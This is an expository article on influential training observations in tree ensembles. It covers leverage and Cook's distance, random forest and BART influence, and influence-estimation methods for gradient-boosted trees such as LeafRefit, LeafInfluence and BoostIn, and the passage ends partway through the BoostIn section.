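# Influential training observations in tree ensembles: measuring their effect on predictions and correcting for it locally

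## Outliers, leverage and influence, and how tree ensembles predict

An influential observation is a training example whose removal would noticeably change a fitted model or its predictions. Cook's distance, which R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, is a standard tool for finding such observations in linear regression. Much prediction from tabular data relies on tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts a single value in each box. The best-known kinds of tree ensemble are random forests, gradient-boosted trees and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). Because the value in a box depends mostly on the training observations inside it, one might expect a bad data point to distort only nearby predictions, and to distort them little if the data set is large.

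Pratola, George and McCulloch (2023), in *Influential Observations in Bayesian Regression Tree Models*, illustrate the harm with a single-input example. They scattered observations around a smooth curve and set two far away from it, "a" in the middle of the input range and "b" at its edge. They fitted a single Bayesian tree and a 200-tree BART model, each with and without the two stray points. These points make little difference over much of the range, but they pull the fit away from the curve near "a" and even further away near "b". Pratola and colleagues found the effect surprisingly strong, since one input and plenty of data are about as favourable as conditions get.

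Later they repeat the set-up with a known formula, the cubic $8(x-0.5)^3$. The data are 100 observations on inputs from 0 to 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Two responses lie three noise standard deviations off the curve, at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1$. Again the edge point has more influence. Neighbours on both sides constrain the fit at a middle point, while an edge point has neighbours on only one side. The cubic is flat at 0.5 and steepest at the ends, so the slope may also contribute, and this example does not separate the two causes.

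### Outliers, leverage and influence in linear regression

Both stray points lie far from the curve but differ in influence, so influence must depend on more than distance from the curve. An outlier is an observation whose response (the quantity to be predicted) lies far from the model's prediction at its inputs. Leverage is the weight that an observation's own response has in the model's fit at its inputs, whatever the value of that response. Influence is how much removing an observation would change the fitted model or a given prediction.

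Penn State's *Influential Points*, a course text, illustrates the difference by adding one point to 20 that lie close to a straight line of slope 5.12. A point added at $x = 4$, in the middle of the others, with a response of 40 where the line predicts 23, is a clear outlier, but the slope only falls to 5.04. A point added at $x = 14$, well beyond the rest, has high leverage, but its response of 68 roughly follows the trend and the slope only falls to 4.93. A point added at $x = 13$ with a response of 15 lowers the slope to 3.32.

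The first of those points still raises the mean squared error, the estimate of the noise variance, from 6.72 to 22.19. This widens the model's uncertainty intervals at every input.

Linear regression has an exact expression for leverage. Let $y$ be the list of $n$ observed responses and $X$ the table of inputs, with one row per observation and a column of ones for the intercept. Least squares gives the fitted values

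$$\hat{y} = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix, because it puts the hat on $y$. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the responses, and the diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the weight of observation $i$'s response in its own fit. That entry is the leverage. Raise $y_i$ by one unit and the fit at its inputs rises by $h_{ii}$ units. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, depend on the inputs alone, and add up to $p$, the number of coefficients including the intercept. With a single input the formula, as lecture notes from UC Irvine give it, is

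$$h_{ii} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2},$$

so a straight line gives the most leverage to the observations furthest from the mean input $\bar{x}$.

Cook's distance measures influence on the whole set of fitted values. Write $\hat{y}_{j(i)}$ for the prediction at observation $j$ from a model trained without observation $i$, and $s^2$ for the mean squared error. Then

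$$D_i = \frac{1}{p\,s^2}\sum_{j}\big(\hat y_{j(i)} - \hat y_j\big)^2 .$$

This looks as if it needs one new fit for every observation. It does not, because in least squares the removal of observation $i$, with residual $e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$, shifts the fit at observation $j$ by exactly $h_{ji}e_i/(1-h_{ii})$. The squares of the entries in column $i$ of the hat matrix add up to $h_{ii}$, so the sum collapses to

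$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2} \times \frac{h_{ii}}{(1-h_{ii})^2}.$$

The first factor grows with the residual and the second with the leverage. Chen, in *Leverage and Influence*, gives an equivalent product in which one factor reflects how well the model fits the observation and the other reflects how far the observation lies from the rest of the data. Because the factors multiply, a small value of one can offset a large value of the other.

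A small data set from Penn State has the points (1, 2), (2, 5), (3, 6) and (4, 9). The least-squares line has residuals of −0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2, leverages of 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, and a mean squared error of 0.4. With two coefficients, Cook's distance is $(0.04/0.8) \times (0.7/0.09) = 0.39$ for the first point and $(0.36/0.8) \times (0.3/0.49) = 0.28$ for the second. The first point has more influence, even though its residual is a third as large, because its leverage is higher. Refitting the line without the first point moves the predictions at the four inputs by 0.47, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.13, and the squares of those shifts, divided by 0.8, add up to the same 0.39.

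High leverage can even hide an outlier. In another four-point example from Penn State, three points lie near a line of slope 1.55, and the fourth sits at $x = 10$ with a response of 2.1, where that line predicts 16.1. The fourth point has a leverage of 0.97. A line fitted to all four points passes within 0.42 of it, closer than to two of the other three. A search for large residuals would therefore miss the point, even though it is 14 units from the line fitted to the other three and its Cook's distance is about 32.

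Real data show the same separation. The course text *Influential Observations* fits savings rates in 50 countries during the 1960s to four inputs, including income growth and the share of the population under 15. The studentized residual in the table is the residual divided by an estimate of its standard deviation.

| Country | Studentized residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
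| Chile | −2.31 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| United States | −0.35 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Japan | 1.60 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Libya | −1.09 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Common cut-offs here are 2 for the residual, 0.24 for leverage and 0.08 for Cook's distance. Chile is an outlier but has neither high leverage nor high influence. The United States has high leverage but almost no influence. Japan is below the residual and leverage cut-offs but is still influential, because it combines a moderate residual with moderate leverage. A less strict leverage cut-off of 0.16, also in use, would have caught it. Libya has the most influence, although its residual is ordinary. Its income was growing very fast because of oil, and removing it raises the estimated coefficient for income growth from 0.41 to 0.61. These results don't show that the Libyan figures are wrong, and the text's author sees no clear need to change the analysis because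 of them. Whether to keep an influential observation is still a matter of judgement.

### Regression trees and three ways to combine them

A regression tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether $x_1$ is below 0.5 and, if so, whether $x_3$ is below 0.2. Each test splits a region of the input space in two. The final regions, called leaves, are boxes in which the tree predicts a single value, so the prediction surface consists of flat steps. In an ordinary tree, that value is the average response of the training observations in the leaf. An observation that shares its leaf with four others therefore has a leverage of one fifth. If its response changes by 5 units and the splits stay where they are, the prediction changes by 1 unit everywhere in that leaf and nowhere else. But the splits may also move, because the algorithm chose them using the same data.

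Single trees predict crudely, and the three ensembles improve on them in different ways. A random forest grows many trees independently, randomly varying the data or inputs each tree may use, and averages their predictions to reduce variance. Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A shrinkage factor scales down each tree's contribution, which limits the effect of any single tree. BART also adds up many small trees, but it specifies a probability model for the whole sum and samples many versions of the sum from that model.

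Tan, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, point out that random forests and boosting are algorithms without an underlying statistical model, which makes it hard to attach an uncertainty to their predictions. BART provides uncertainty estimates automatically, and its accuracy is similar. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008), who introduced the method in *BART*, compared the three on 840 train-test splits of 42 data sets, dividing each method's error by the lowest error that any method achieved on the split. The median ratio was 1.053 for random forests and 1.068 for boosting, both tuned by cross-validation, and 1.055 for BART at its default settings. Tuning BART as well lowered its ratio to 1.037. According to *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression* (2026), BART and its variants have consistently performed best in the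 competitions of the Society for Causal Inference. An undetected bad observation in a BART fit can therefore affect an estimate of a treatment's effect.

### The BART model and its priors

BART models a response $Y$ at inputs $x$ as the sum of what $m$ trees predict there, plus normally distributed noise:

$$f(x) = g_1(x) + g_2(x) + \dots + g_m(x), \qquad Y \sim N\big(f(x),\, \sigma^2\big).$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is the value of the leaf of tree $j$ into which $x$ falls, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each tree has a structure, defined by its splits, and a set of leaf values. The number of trees, $m$, is usually 200. A sum of that many trees could fit almost any pattern in the data, including noise. The prior limits this. It is a probability distribution over trees, leaf values and noise levels, set before the model is fitted to the data. Chipman and colleagues designed each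 part of the prior so that every tree contributes only a little to the sum.

For tree depth, the prior probability that a node at depth $d$ splits is

$$\alpha(1+d)^{-\beta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.95,\ \beta = 2.$$

The root, at depth 0, splits with probability 0.95, its children with probability 0.24 and their children with probability 0.11. Under these settings a tree has one leaf with probability 0.05, two leaves with probability 0.55, three with 0.28, four with 0.09 and five or more with 0.03. The input to split on and the split point are drawn uniformly at random from those available. Larger trees remain possible if the data support them.

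For leaf values, the software first rescales the responses to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Each leaf value then has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma_\mu = \frac{0.5}{k\sqrt{m}}, \qquad k = 2.$$

With 200 trees this is about 0.018, under 2% of the range of the responses. A prediction is the sum of 200 such values, so its prior standard deviation is 0.25, and two standard deviations either way just cover the observed range.

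The noise variance has a scaled inverse chi-squared prior, $\sigma^2 \sim \nu\lambda/\chi^2_\nu$, with $\nu = 3$. Chipman and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that $\sigma$ has a 90% prior probability of falling below a rough overestimate of its value, usually the residual standard deviation from a linear regression on the same data.

Besides these priors, most BART software requires every leaf to hold at least $n_0$ observations (5 by default). This rule matters for influence because a tree with exactly $n_0$ observations in some leaf could not have arisen if any one of them had been removed from the data set.

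Because of two of these choices, a bad observation can affect the fit far from its own inputs. The leaf prior takes its scale from the smallest and largest responses, so one extreme response that doubles the range also doubles the prior spread of every leaf value in every tree, in the original units. And $\sigma$ is a single number for the whole input space, so an outlier that raises it raises the estimated noise everywhere, much as the outlier on the Penn State line widened the intervals at every input.

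### Posterior draws and importance sampling

The prior and the data determine the posterior, which is the distribution of trees, leaf values and noise level $\sigma$ given the data. No formula gives this distribution directly, so BART samples from it. The sampler starts with 200 trees that have no splits and then cycles through them. For each tree, it subtracts the predictions of all the other trees from the responses and treats the residuals as that tree's data. It then proposes one of four changes: splitting a leaf (probability 0.25), merging a pair of leaves (0.25), changing a split rule (0.40) or swapping the rules of a parent and child node (0.10). It accepts or rejects the change according to how well the altered tree agrees with the prior and the residuals, then draws new leaf values for the tree from a normal distribution. After each full cycle, it draws a new $\sigma$.

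Each cycle ends with one posterior draw, a complete sampled version of the model with all its trees, leaf values and noise level. In their comparison, Chipman and colleagues typically discarded the first 200 draws and kept the next 1,000. The prediction at an input is the average of the kept draws' predictions there, and the spread of those predictions gives an uncertainty interval.

These draws only approximate the posterior, and work by Tan and colleagues suggests that the approximation may be poor in large data sets. They proved that, for a slightly modified sampler and inputs with a finite number of values, the time needed to reach the region of high posterior probability grows with the number of training observations. In one additive setting, it grows at least as fast as the square root of that number. Their simulations with the standard sampler on six data sets showed the same trend,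 which was weaker with more trees. Any correction that starts from existing draws carries over any error in those draws.

Importance sampling uses draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another. Each draw is weighted by its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it, and a weighted average replaces the plain one. For example, a long record of rolls of a fair die can be used to estimate the average roll of a loaded die that shows a six half of the time and each other face a tenth of the time. Every six in the record gets a weight of $0.5/(1/6) = 3$, and every other roll gets a weight of $0.1/(1/6) = 0.6$. The weighted average is about 4.5, the loaded die's true mean. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the result, because the average divides by their sum. The method works badly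 if the two distributions differ a lot, because a few draws then carry nearly all the weight and thousands of draws are no more informative than a handful. For an influential observation, the draws come from the posterior given all the data, and the distribution of interest is the posterior without that observation.

### Why "local" is weak protection

The argument for ignoring influential observations in tree ensembles is that their effects are local. A single distant point can tilt a fitted straight line and change predictions across the whole input range, whereas a leaf value affects predictions only within its own box. In the one-input example, the damage does stay near the stray points. But with many inputs, a box that is narrow along one input can still be wide along others.

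If 500 observations are spread evenly over inputs that each run from 0 to 1, a cube-shaped box must fill 1% of the space to hold five of them on average, the default minimum for a leaf. With one input, the box covers 1% of the range. With five inputs, it has to span 40% of the range of every input, and with ten inputs, 63%. An outlier can then distort predictions at points that no analyst would call similar to it. Adding inputs also puts more observations near an edge. With one input, 10% of the observations lie within 0.05 of an end of the range. With ten inputs, 65% lie that close to an end on at least one input, and influence was larger near the edge in the one-input example.

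BART's leaves are wider still. More than half of the trees under its prior have a single split, and a leaf of such a tree spans the full range of every input variable but one. A bad observation falls in one leaf of each of the 200 trees, often along with a large part of the data, and slightly shifts the value of each of those leaves. Any locality in BART comes from summing the trees. Points close to the bad observation share nearly all of its leaves, so their predictions include nearly all of these shifts, while distant points share fewer leaves and are affected less. Pratola and colleagues conclude that "local" is a misnomer for large data sets with many input variables.

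## How one training observation reaches a prediction

A training observation affects a tree's predictions through two paths. In the leaf-value path, its response enters the average of the leaf it falls in, and so affects the prediction at every point in that leaf. In the split path, the observation helps decide where the tree splits, and so which observations share a leaf. As O'Connell (2026) points out in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, the set of observations that a tree averages depends on the responses even if the inputs are fixed.

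### The leaf-value path in a random forest

Take a forest of $B$ trees and a prediction point $x$. Let $L_b(x)$ be the leaf of tree $b$ that contains $x$, and $|L_b(x)|$ the number of training observations in it. The forest's prediction is an average, over trees, of leaf averages. Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Local Linear Forests*, rearrange this double average so that each response appears once:

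$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i \in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}\,y_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i \in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if observation $i$ lies in the leaf and 0 otherwise. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so a forest prediction is a weighted average of the training responses. In *Forest Guided Smoothing*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) compare the weights to a smoothing kernel, which gives nearby observations more weight. But in a forest, the size and shape of the neighbourhood vary across the feature space.

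Suppose a forest has three trees. In the first, a training observation shares a leaf of 5 observations with the prediction point. In the second, they share a leaf of 10. In the third, they fall in different leaves. The observation's weight in the prediction is $(1/5 + 1/10 + 0)/3 = 0.1$. If the observation's response rises by 10 units and the splits don't change, the prediction rises by 1 unit.

Most forests train each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the data set, so an observation may occur several times in one tree and not at all in another. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) therefore counts how many times each observation occurs in a leaf. An observation that occurs twice in a leaf of 10 gets a weight of 2/10 in that tree, and a weight of zero in any tree whose sample omits it. Any given observation is in the samples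 of about 63% of the trees.

An observation's leverage is its weight at its own inputs, and in a forest it can be very high. In the Python library scikit-learn, the default minimum leaf size for forests is 1, so trees grow until nearly every leaf holds a single distinct observation. About 63% of the trees are trained on any given observation, and each of those trees predicts its response exactly at its inputs, so its leverage is about 0.63 however large the data set is. That is close to the leverage of 0.7 for the end points in Penn State's example of a line fitted to four points.

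### Why a weight is not a deletion effect

The weight gives the effect of changing a response. Removing the observation is different, because the others in the leaf then share out its weight. If a leaf holds $k$ observations and the other $k-1$ have mean $\bar y_{-i}$, removing observation $i$ moves the leaf's value by $(y_i - \bar y_{-i})/k$. With the splits fixed, the forest's prediction moves by

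$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i \in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}\,\big(y_i - \bar y_{b,-i}\big),$$

where $\bar y_{b,-i}$ is the mean of the other observations in that leaf of tree $b$.

In the three-tree forest, suppose the observation's response is 20 and all the other responses in its two shared leaves are 0. The leaf values are 4 and 2. Removing the observation reduces both to 0, so the prediction falls by $(4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2$. If the other responses are also 20, the observation's weight is still 0.1, but removing it doesn't change the prediction.

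The shift above is the same product of weight and misfit as in linear regression. A leaf average is a least-squares fit with only an intercept, so each observation has leverage $1/k$, and the least-squares deletion formula gives exactly that shift. But the formula is undefined for a leaf that holds only the removed observation. Fully grown forests consist largely of such leaves, and deleting the only observation in one must change the tree itself.

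### How many training examples a prediction rests on

The weights also make it possible to explain a forest's prediction by listing the training examples that contributed to it. Boström counted the examples with a weight above zero, using data on how about 4,200 chemical compounds divide between octanol and water. With 100 trees and leaves as small as one observation, about 54 of the roughly 3,800 training compounds contributed to a prediction.

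That number depended heavily on the ensemble's settings. Going from 100 to 1,500 trees raised it to 323 and barely improved accuracy. Increasing the minimum leaf size from 1 to 5 raised it from 54 to 267 and made the predictions slightly worse. Larger leaves spread an observation's response more thinly over more predictions. In a single tree grown on the whole data set, an observation in a leaf of $k$ observations has weight $1/k$ at each of the $k$ training inputs there, so its weights at the training inputs add up to 1.

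A few training examples have much of the weight in a prediction. In a forest of 500 trees with more detailed chemical features, an average of 137.5 compounds had some weight, but the top one had 22% of the total and the top five had 48%. If the top compound's recorded value were wrong by 5 units, a typical prediction would be off by about 1.1. When Boström predicted from only the top-weighted examples, rescaling their weights to add up to 1, fifteen were enough to match the full forest's error.

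In handwritten digit classification, by contrast, a prediction rested on 5,847 training images on average, and the top image had under 1% of the weight. One wrong label would therefore hardly change the prediction through the leaf averages. Using only the ten images with the most weight for each prediction gave slightly better accuracy than the whole forest, 97.4% against 97.2%. The other images still helped to choose the splits that produced the weights, so this result doesn't show that training could do without them.

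### The split path

CART, the standard algorithm for growing regression trees, tries every available cut on every input and keeps the one that most reduces the squared errors around the leaf averages. For a node of $N$ observations divided into groups of $N_L$ and $N_R$, the reduction is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{N_L N_R}{N}\,(\bar y_L - \bar y_R)^2 .$$

Xu, Cai and Tan (2026), in *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART*, divide this formula by the size of the whole data set, which does not change the ranking of splits. The first factor is larger for more even splits. For a node of 20 observations, it is 5 when the node is cut in half and 0.95 when one observation is separated from the other 19. But the difference in means is squared, so a single extreme response can outweigh the advantage of an even split.

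In an example with 20 observations ordered along one input, the first ten have response 0 and the last ten have response 1. The best split is in the middle, with a gain of 5. Now only the last response changes.

| Last response | Minimum leaf size | Best first split | Value of the last leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 19 and 1 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 and 10 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 and 5 | 3.8 |

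When the outlier has a response of 5 and there is no minimum leaf size, splitting it off alone has a gain of 19.5, compared with 9.8 for the split in the middle. The next split can still fall at the true step, so the outlier ends up alone in a small box. This supports the common view, also found in the review *Arbres CART et Forêts aléatoires, Importance et sélection de variables* (2016), that an outlier mainly contaminates its own leaf. With a minimum leaf size of 5, the outlier can't be split off alone. It either stays in the right-hand half and raises that half's value by 0.4 or, if it is extreme enough, takes four ordinary neighbours with it into a leaf whose value is far too high for them.

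A tree needs two cuts to isolate an outlier in the middle of a feature's range, or one if the outlier is at the end. Stopping rules do little to prevent this. Xu and colleagues show that refusing splits with a small gain keeps a tree from splitting on noise, but their proof assumes responses without heavy tails, and a split that isolates an outlier has a large gain.

An observation can change the splits without being an outlier. Suppose 20 observations have two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Six have yes on both inputs and a response of 1, and six have no on both and a response of 0. Each of the two mixed combinations has four observations, two with a response of 1 and two with a response of 0. Splitting on either input then gives the same gain. If one observation with yes on $x_1$ and no on $x_2$ has its response raised from 1 to 1.1, the tree splits on $x_1$, because that split now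 has a gain of 1.86 and the split on $x_2$ has a gain of 1.74.

Without that observation, the gains are 1.58 for $x_1$ and 2.25 for $x_2$, so the tree splits on $x_2$ instead. If it stops after one split, its prediction for a case with yes on $x_1$ and no on $x_2$ drops from 0.81 to 0.11. With the split held fixed, the prediction would have dropped only to 0.78. Many influence estimates for boosted trees assume that the tree's structure stays fixed, although *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) reports that removing a single observation can change it. The change of split matters here only because the tree stops early; if it went on to split on the other input, either order would produce the same four boxes.

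Near-ties are most likely where little signal is left, and CART tends to make lopsided splits there. *Covariance-Driven Regression Trees* (2026) reports simulations in which CART's splits cluster near the ends of the range when the input is uninformative and near the middle when the signal is strong. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for one input and normally distributed noise. In a large node of $m$ observations where the signal is very weak relative to the noise, the chance that the best split leaves fewer than $\sqrt m$ observations on one side is at least about 18%. For a node of 10,000 observations, that means fewer than 100 on one side. The proof covers nodes fixed in advance, and the result has not yet been proved for nodes that CART itself has chosen. If it holds for those too, ordinary observations near the edge of a node will often gain high leverage by chance.

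### How far both paths together can move a forest

Averaging many trees dampens these flips, since each tree is grown on a different sample. It also lets us measure both paths at once. In trees whose bootstrap samples missed an observation, the splits were made without it, so the average of those trees is the prediction of a forest grown without that observation. Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023) rely on this in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 miss any given observation.

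Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a limit on the effect of removal when a model averages over many resamples, whatever method it fits to each one. For bootstrap samples and a very large number of trees, the share of the $n$ observations whose removal would move a given prediction by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the response range is at most about

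$$\frac{0.43}{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Multiplying the share by $n$ gives a count. At most 43 observations can move a given prediction by more than a tenth of the range, and at most one can move it by more than half. These limits don't depend on the size of the data set. With more data, influential observations make up a smaller share, but the theorem doesn't imply that there are fewer of them.

For the most influential observation, the guarantee is much weaker. Soloff and colleagues show that removing it can move a prediction by at most 63% of the range, because 63% of the samples contain it, and that a method that memorises its training data reaches this limit. Fully grown trees come close to memorising at the training inputs. Trees trained on the observation predict its response there, and the rest are unaffected by it. Removing it therefore moves the prediction at its inputs by 0.63 times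 the gap between its response and what the forest would predict without it.

An outlier also widens the range of the responses. Wang and colleagues extend the result to responses with no fixed limits, for forests as standard packages build them. For a given data set, their bound on the share of influential observations grows with the square of the largest absolute response, so one value ten times larger than any other makes the bound a hundred times looser. The bound may be pessimistic, since forests appeared to remain stable in their simulations even with very heavy-tailed responses. But like the earlier result, it describes the effect of removing a typical observation.

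### Does learned structure matter in BART?

The leaf-value path is also simple in BART. Once the trees and the noise level are fixed, the average prediction comes from a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on a table of zeros and ones that records which leaves each observation falls in. The prediction is again a weighted sum of the responses, but the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

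In the split path, removing an observation changes how often the sampler draws each tree structure. Reweighting the posterior draws near the removed observation, as Pratola and colleagues do, can account for both paths because each draw has its own trees.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, McCartan and Huang (2026) tested how much BART's learned structure contributes to its accuracy. They took the trees from the sampler's first and last iterations, kept each set's splits fixed, fitted new leaf values and compared the results on held-out data. When predicting the age of 4,177 abalone from eight measurements, the last iteration's trees were clearly better if both sets were small. The gap narrowed as the number of trees grew and was small at 500.

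Fifteen other data sets showed broadly the same pattern, with several exceptions. McCartan and Huang suspect that the exceptions came from few observations per input and a badly tuned prior on the leaf values. Tuning that prior made the results more consistent. The largest remaining gap was in the cane data set, where some inputs are categorical with many levels.

They also prove that, for trees that use the same split at every node of a given depth, the BART prior approaches a Gaussian process as the number of trees grows. A Gaussian process is a model in which the function's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The correlation between two points is the probability that a random tree from the prior puts them in the same leaf, which depends only on the inputs. In this limit, with the settings fixed, an observation's response affects the prediction only through a weighted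 sum of the responses, and no longer by changing the splits.

Actual BART models differ noticeably from that limit. Petrillo (2024), in *On the Gaussian process limit of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, compared the two on the 42 data sets from the original BART study. The limit predicted worse than standard BART at matching settings and came close to BART's accuracy only after tuning. In McCartan and Huang's comparison, full BART was the most accurate method overall. Ridge regression on 200 random trees plus the original inputs did about as well as a random forest, but its $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was about 0.2 below BART's on servo, a small data set.

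These results suggest that in a BART model with hundreds of trees, an observation affects predictions mostly through the leaf values, so the fixed-structure assumption would be safer there than in a single tree. But McCartan and Huang did not remove any observations, and two sets of trees can be equally accurate overall and still differ near one bad point. Held-out $R^2$ is also insensitive to local errors. If an outlier's effect on the splits added an independent error of one standard deviation of the response to 1% of the test predictions, $R^2$ would fall by only 0.01.

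## Estimating influence in gradient-boosted trees

A random forest averages separate trees, so if the splits are held fixed, the effect of removing an observation follows from the leaf averages alone. Influence is harder to estimate in boosted trees because each tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Removing an observation changes a leaf value in the first tree, which changes the errors that the second tree fits for every other observation in that leaf.

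Suppose boosting starts from a prediction of zero, and four observations with responses 0, 0, 0 and 8 share a leaf in the first tree. Their mean error is 2. With a shrinkage factor of 0.5 (larger than usual, to simplify the arithmetic), the tree adds 1 to all four predictions and leaves errors of −1, −1, −1 and 7. A fifth observation is in another leaf of the first tree, where every response is 0. In the second tree, it shares a leaf with the third observation. Their mean error is −0.5, so the second tree lowers the prediction there by 0.25.

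Without the outlier, every prediction would have stayed at 0. The outlier has therefore lowered the prediction at a point it never shared a leaf with, even though its own response is high. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the cascade effect in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*.

### The fixed-structure assumption

An observation's effect on the splits also reaches further in boosting, because a new split in an early tree changes the errors that all later trees fit. In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) ignore this effect and assume that removing an observation changes the leaf values but not the splits. This fixed-structure assumption avoids the search for splits, which is often the slowest part of training.

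The justification for assuming that the splits stay fixed is that leaf values and splits respond differently to small changes in an observation's weight. As the weight falls gradually from 1 to 0, the leaf values change smoothly, while the splits stay where they are for a while and may then jump. The assumption therefore holds for a small enough change in weight but may not hold when the observation is removed entirely.

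The methods below also need a rule for leaf values. Boosting libraries typically use

$$\theta = -\frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sum_j h_j + \lambda},$$

where the sums run over the observations in the leaf, $g_j$ and $h_j$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to observation $j$'s current prediction, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large values. If the loss is half the squared error, $g_j$ is minus the current error and $h_j$ is 1. Without a penalty, the leaf value is then the mean error in the leaf.

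### LeafRefit

LeafRefit repeats the training run without one observation but keeps all the splits. It drops the observation from its leaf in the first tree and recomputes that leaf's value. It then updates the predictions of the other training observations and recalculates their errors. In the second tree, it drops the observation from its leaf and uses the new errors to recompute every leaf value. It does the same for each later tree, and the new leaf values then give a new prediction for any case. In the five-observation example, LeafRefit gives the correct shift of 0.25.

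LeafRefit accounts for how a change in one tree's leaf values affects later trees, but it keeps the splits fixed. Testing one observation requires a pass that visits each of the $n$ training observations once in each of the $T$ trees, so testing every observation takes on the order of $Tn^2$ steps.

That omission can make the results very inaccurate. Sharchilev and colleagues tested its effect on the Adult data set, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. They divided the training observations according to whether removing each one changed the structure of the trees, and sampled 2,000 from each group. For each test case, they compared LeafRefit's ranking of the observations with the ranking from true leave-one-out refits. Their agreement score gives more weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for a perfect match. It was 1.00 for observations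 whose removal left the structure unchanged and 0.10 for the others.

In the same experiment, a faster version of LeafRefit that does not track the cascade scored only 0.38 in the unchanged group. Tracking the cascade through the eight most affected leaves of each tree raised the score to 0.87.

### LeafInfluence and the first-order gap

LeafInfluence replaces the removal with a derivative. Give observation $i$ a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 in ordinary training, and ask how each leaf value responds to a tiny change in that weight. For squared error without a penalty, the derivative for a leaf of $k$ observations in tree $t$ is

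$$\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{k}\Big[\mathbf 1\{i \in \text{leaf}\}\,(r_{t,i} - \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{leaf}} J_{t-1,j}\Big].$$

Here $r_{t,i}$ is observation $i$'s error before tree $t$, and $J_{t-1,j}$ is the derivative of observation $j$'s prediction after the first $t-1$ trees. The first term is the direct effect, which exists only in the leaf that holds observation $i$. The second term is the cascade, which has a minus sign because a higher earlier prediction leaves a smaller error to fit. After tree $t$, $J_{t,j}$ equals $J_{t-1,j}$ plus the shrinkage factor times the derivative for observation $j$'s leaf.

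The derivative of the prediction at a point is the sum of the shrunken derivatives for the leaves that contain the point. Removing a training observation changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect on the prediction is minus that derivative. To estimate the effect on a test case's loss, Sharchilev and colleagues multiply this estimate by the derivative of the loss at the final prediction.

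For the leaf with errors 0, 0, 0 and 8, the value is 2 and the derivative for the last observation is $(8-2)/4 = 1.5$. LeafInfluence therefore estimates that removing this observation would lower the leaf value by 1.5, but it would actually lower it by 2, to 0.

The gap is due to the outlier's leverage. The outlier makes up a quarter of the leaf, so it has pulled the leaf value a quarter of the way from the other observations' mean to its own error. That leaves it 6 from the leaf value, compared with 8 from the others' mean. In general, the first-order estimate for a leaf of $k$ observations is the exact change multiplied by one minus the leverage, $1 - 1/k$, so it is 5% too small in a leaf of 20 and half the true size in a leaf of two. The error carries through the cascade, and in the two-tree example LeafInfluence gives 0.19 at the fifth observation instead of 0.25.

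When an observation is alone in its leaf, the leaf value equals the observation's own error, so the direct term is zero however extreme the response. An outlier that the trees have completely isolated can therefore appear to have little influence. This underestimate is greatest for observations with high leverage, so it can change how observations rank as well as the size of their scores.

The derivative has one advantage over LeafRefit because the fixed-structure assumption holds for a tiny change in an observation's weight. In the Adult experiment, LeafInfluence matched the true derivative perfectly in both groups. But the derivative doesn't show the effect of removing an observation entirely if that would change the splits.

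Sharchilev and colleagues report that the recursion takes $Tn^2$ steps for all observations, while Brophy and colleagues report $Tn^3$. The recursion needs one sum over the training data per tree for each removed observation, which supports the lower figure. Much of the computation also consists of matrix products that run quickly in parallel.

### BoostIn

Brophy and colleagues developed BoostIn from TracIn, a method for neural networks that follows a training example's effect on a test case through the training run. BoostIn treats each new tree as one training step. At each step it estimates how much observation $i$ changed the loss on a test case $e$, but only if both lie in the same leaf:

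$$\text{BoostIn}(i,e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf 1\{\text{same leaf in tree } t\}\;\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}\Big|_{f_t(x_e)}\;\eta\;\frac{g_{t,i} + h_{t,i}\,\theta_t}{\sum_j h_{t,j} + \lambda}.$$

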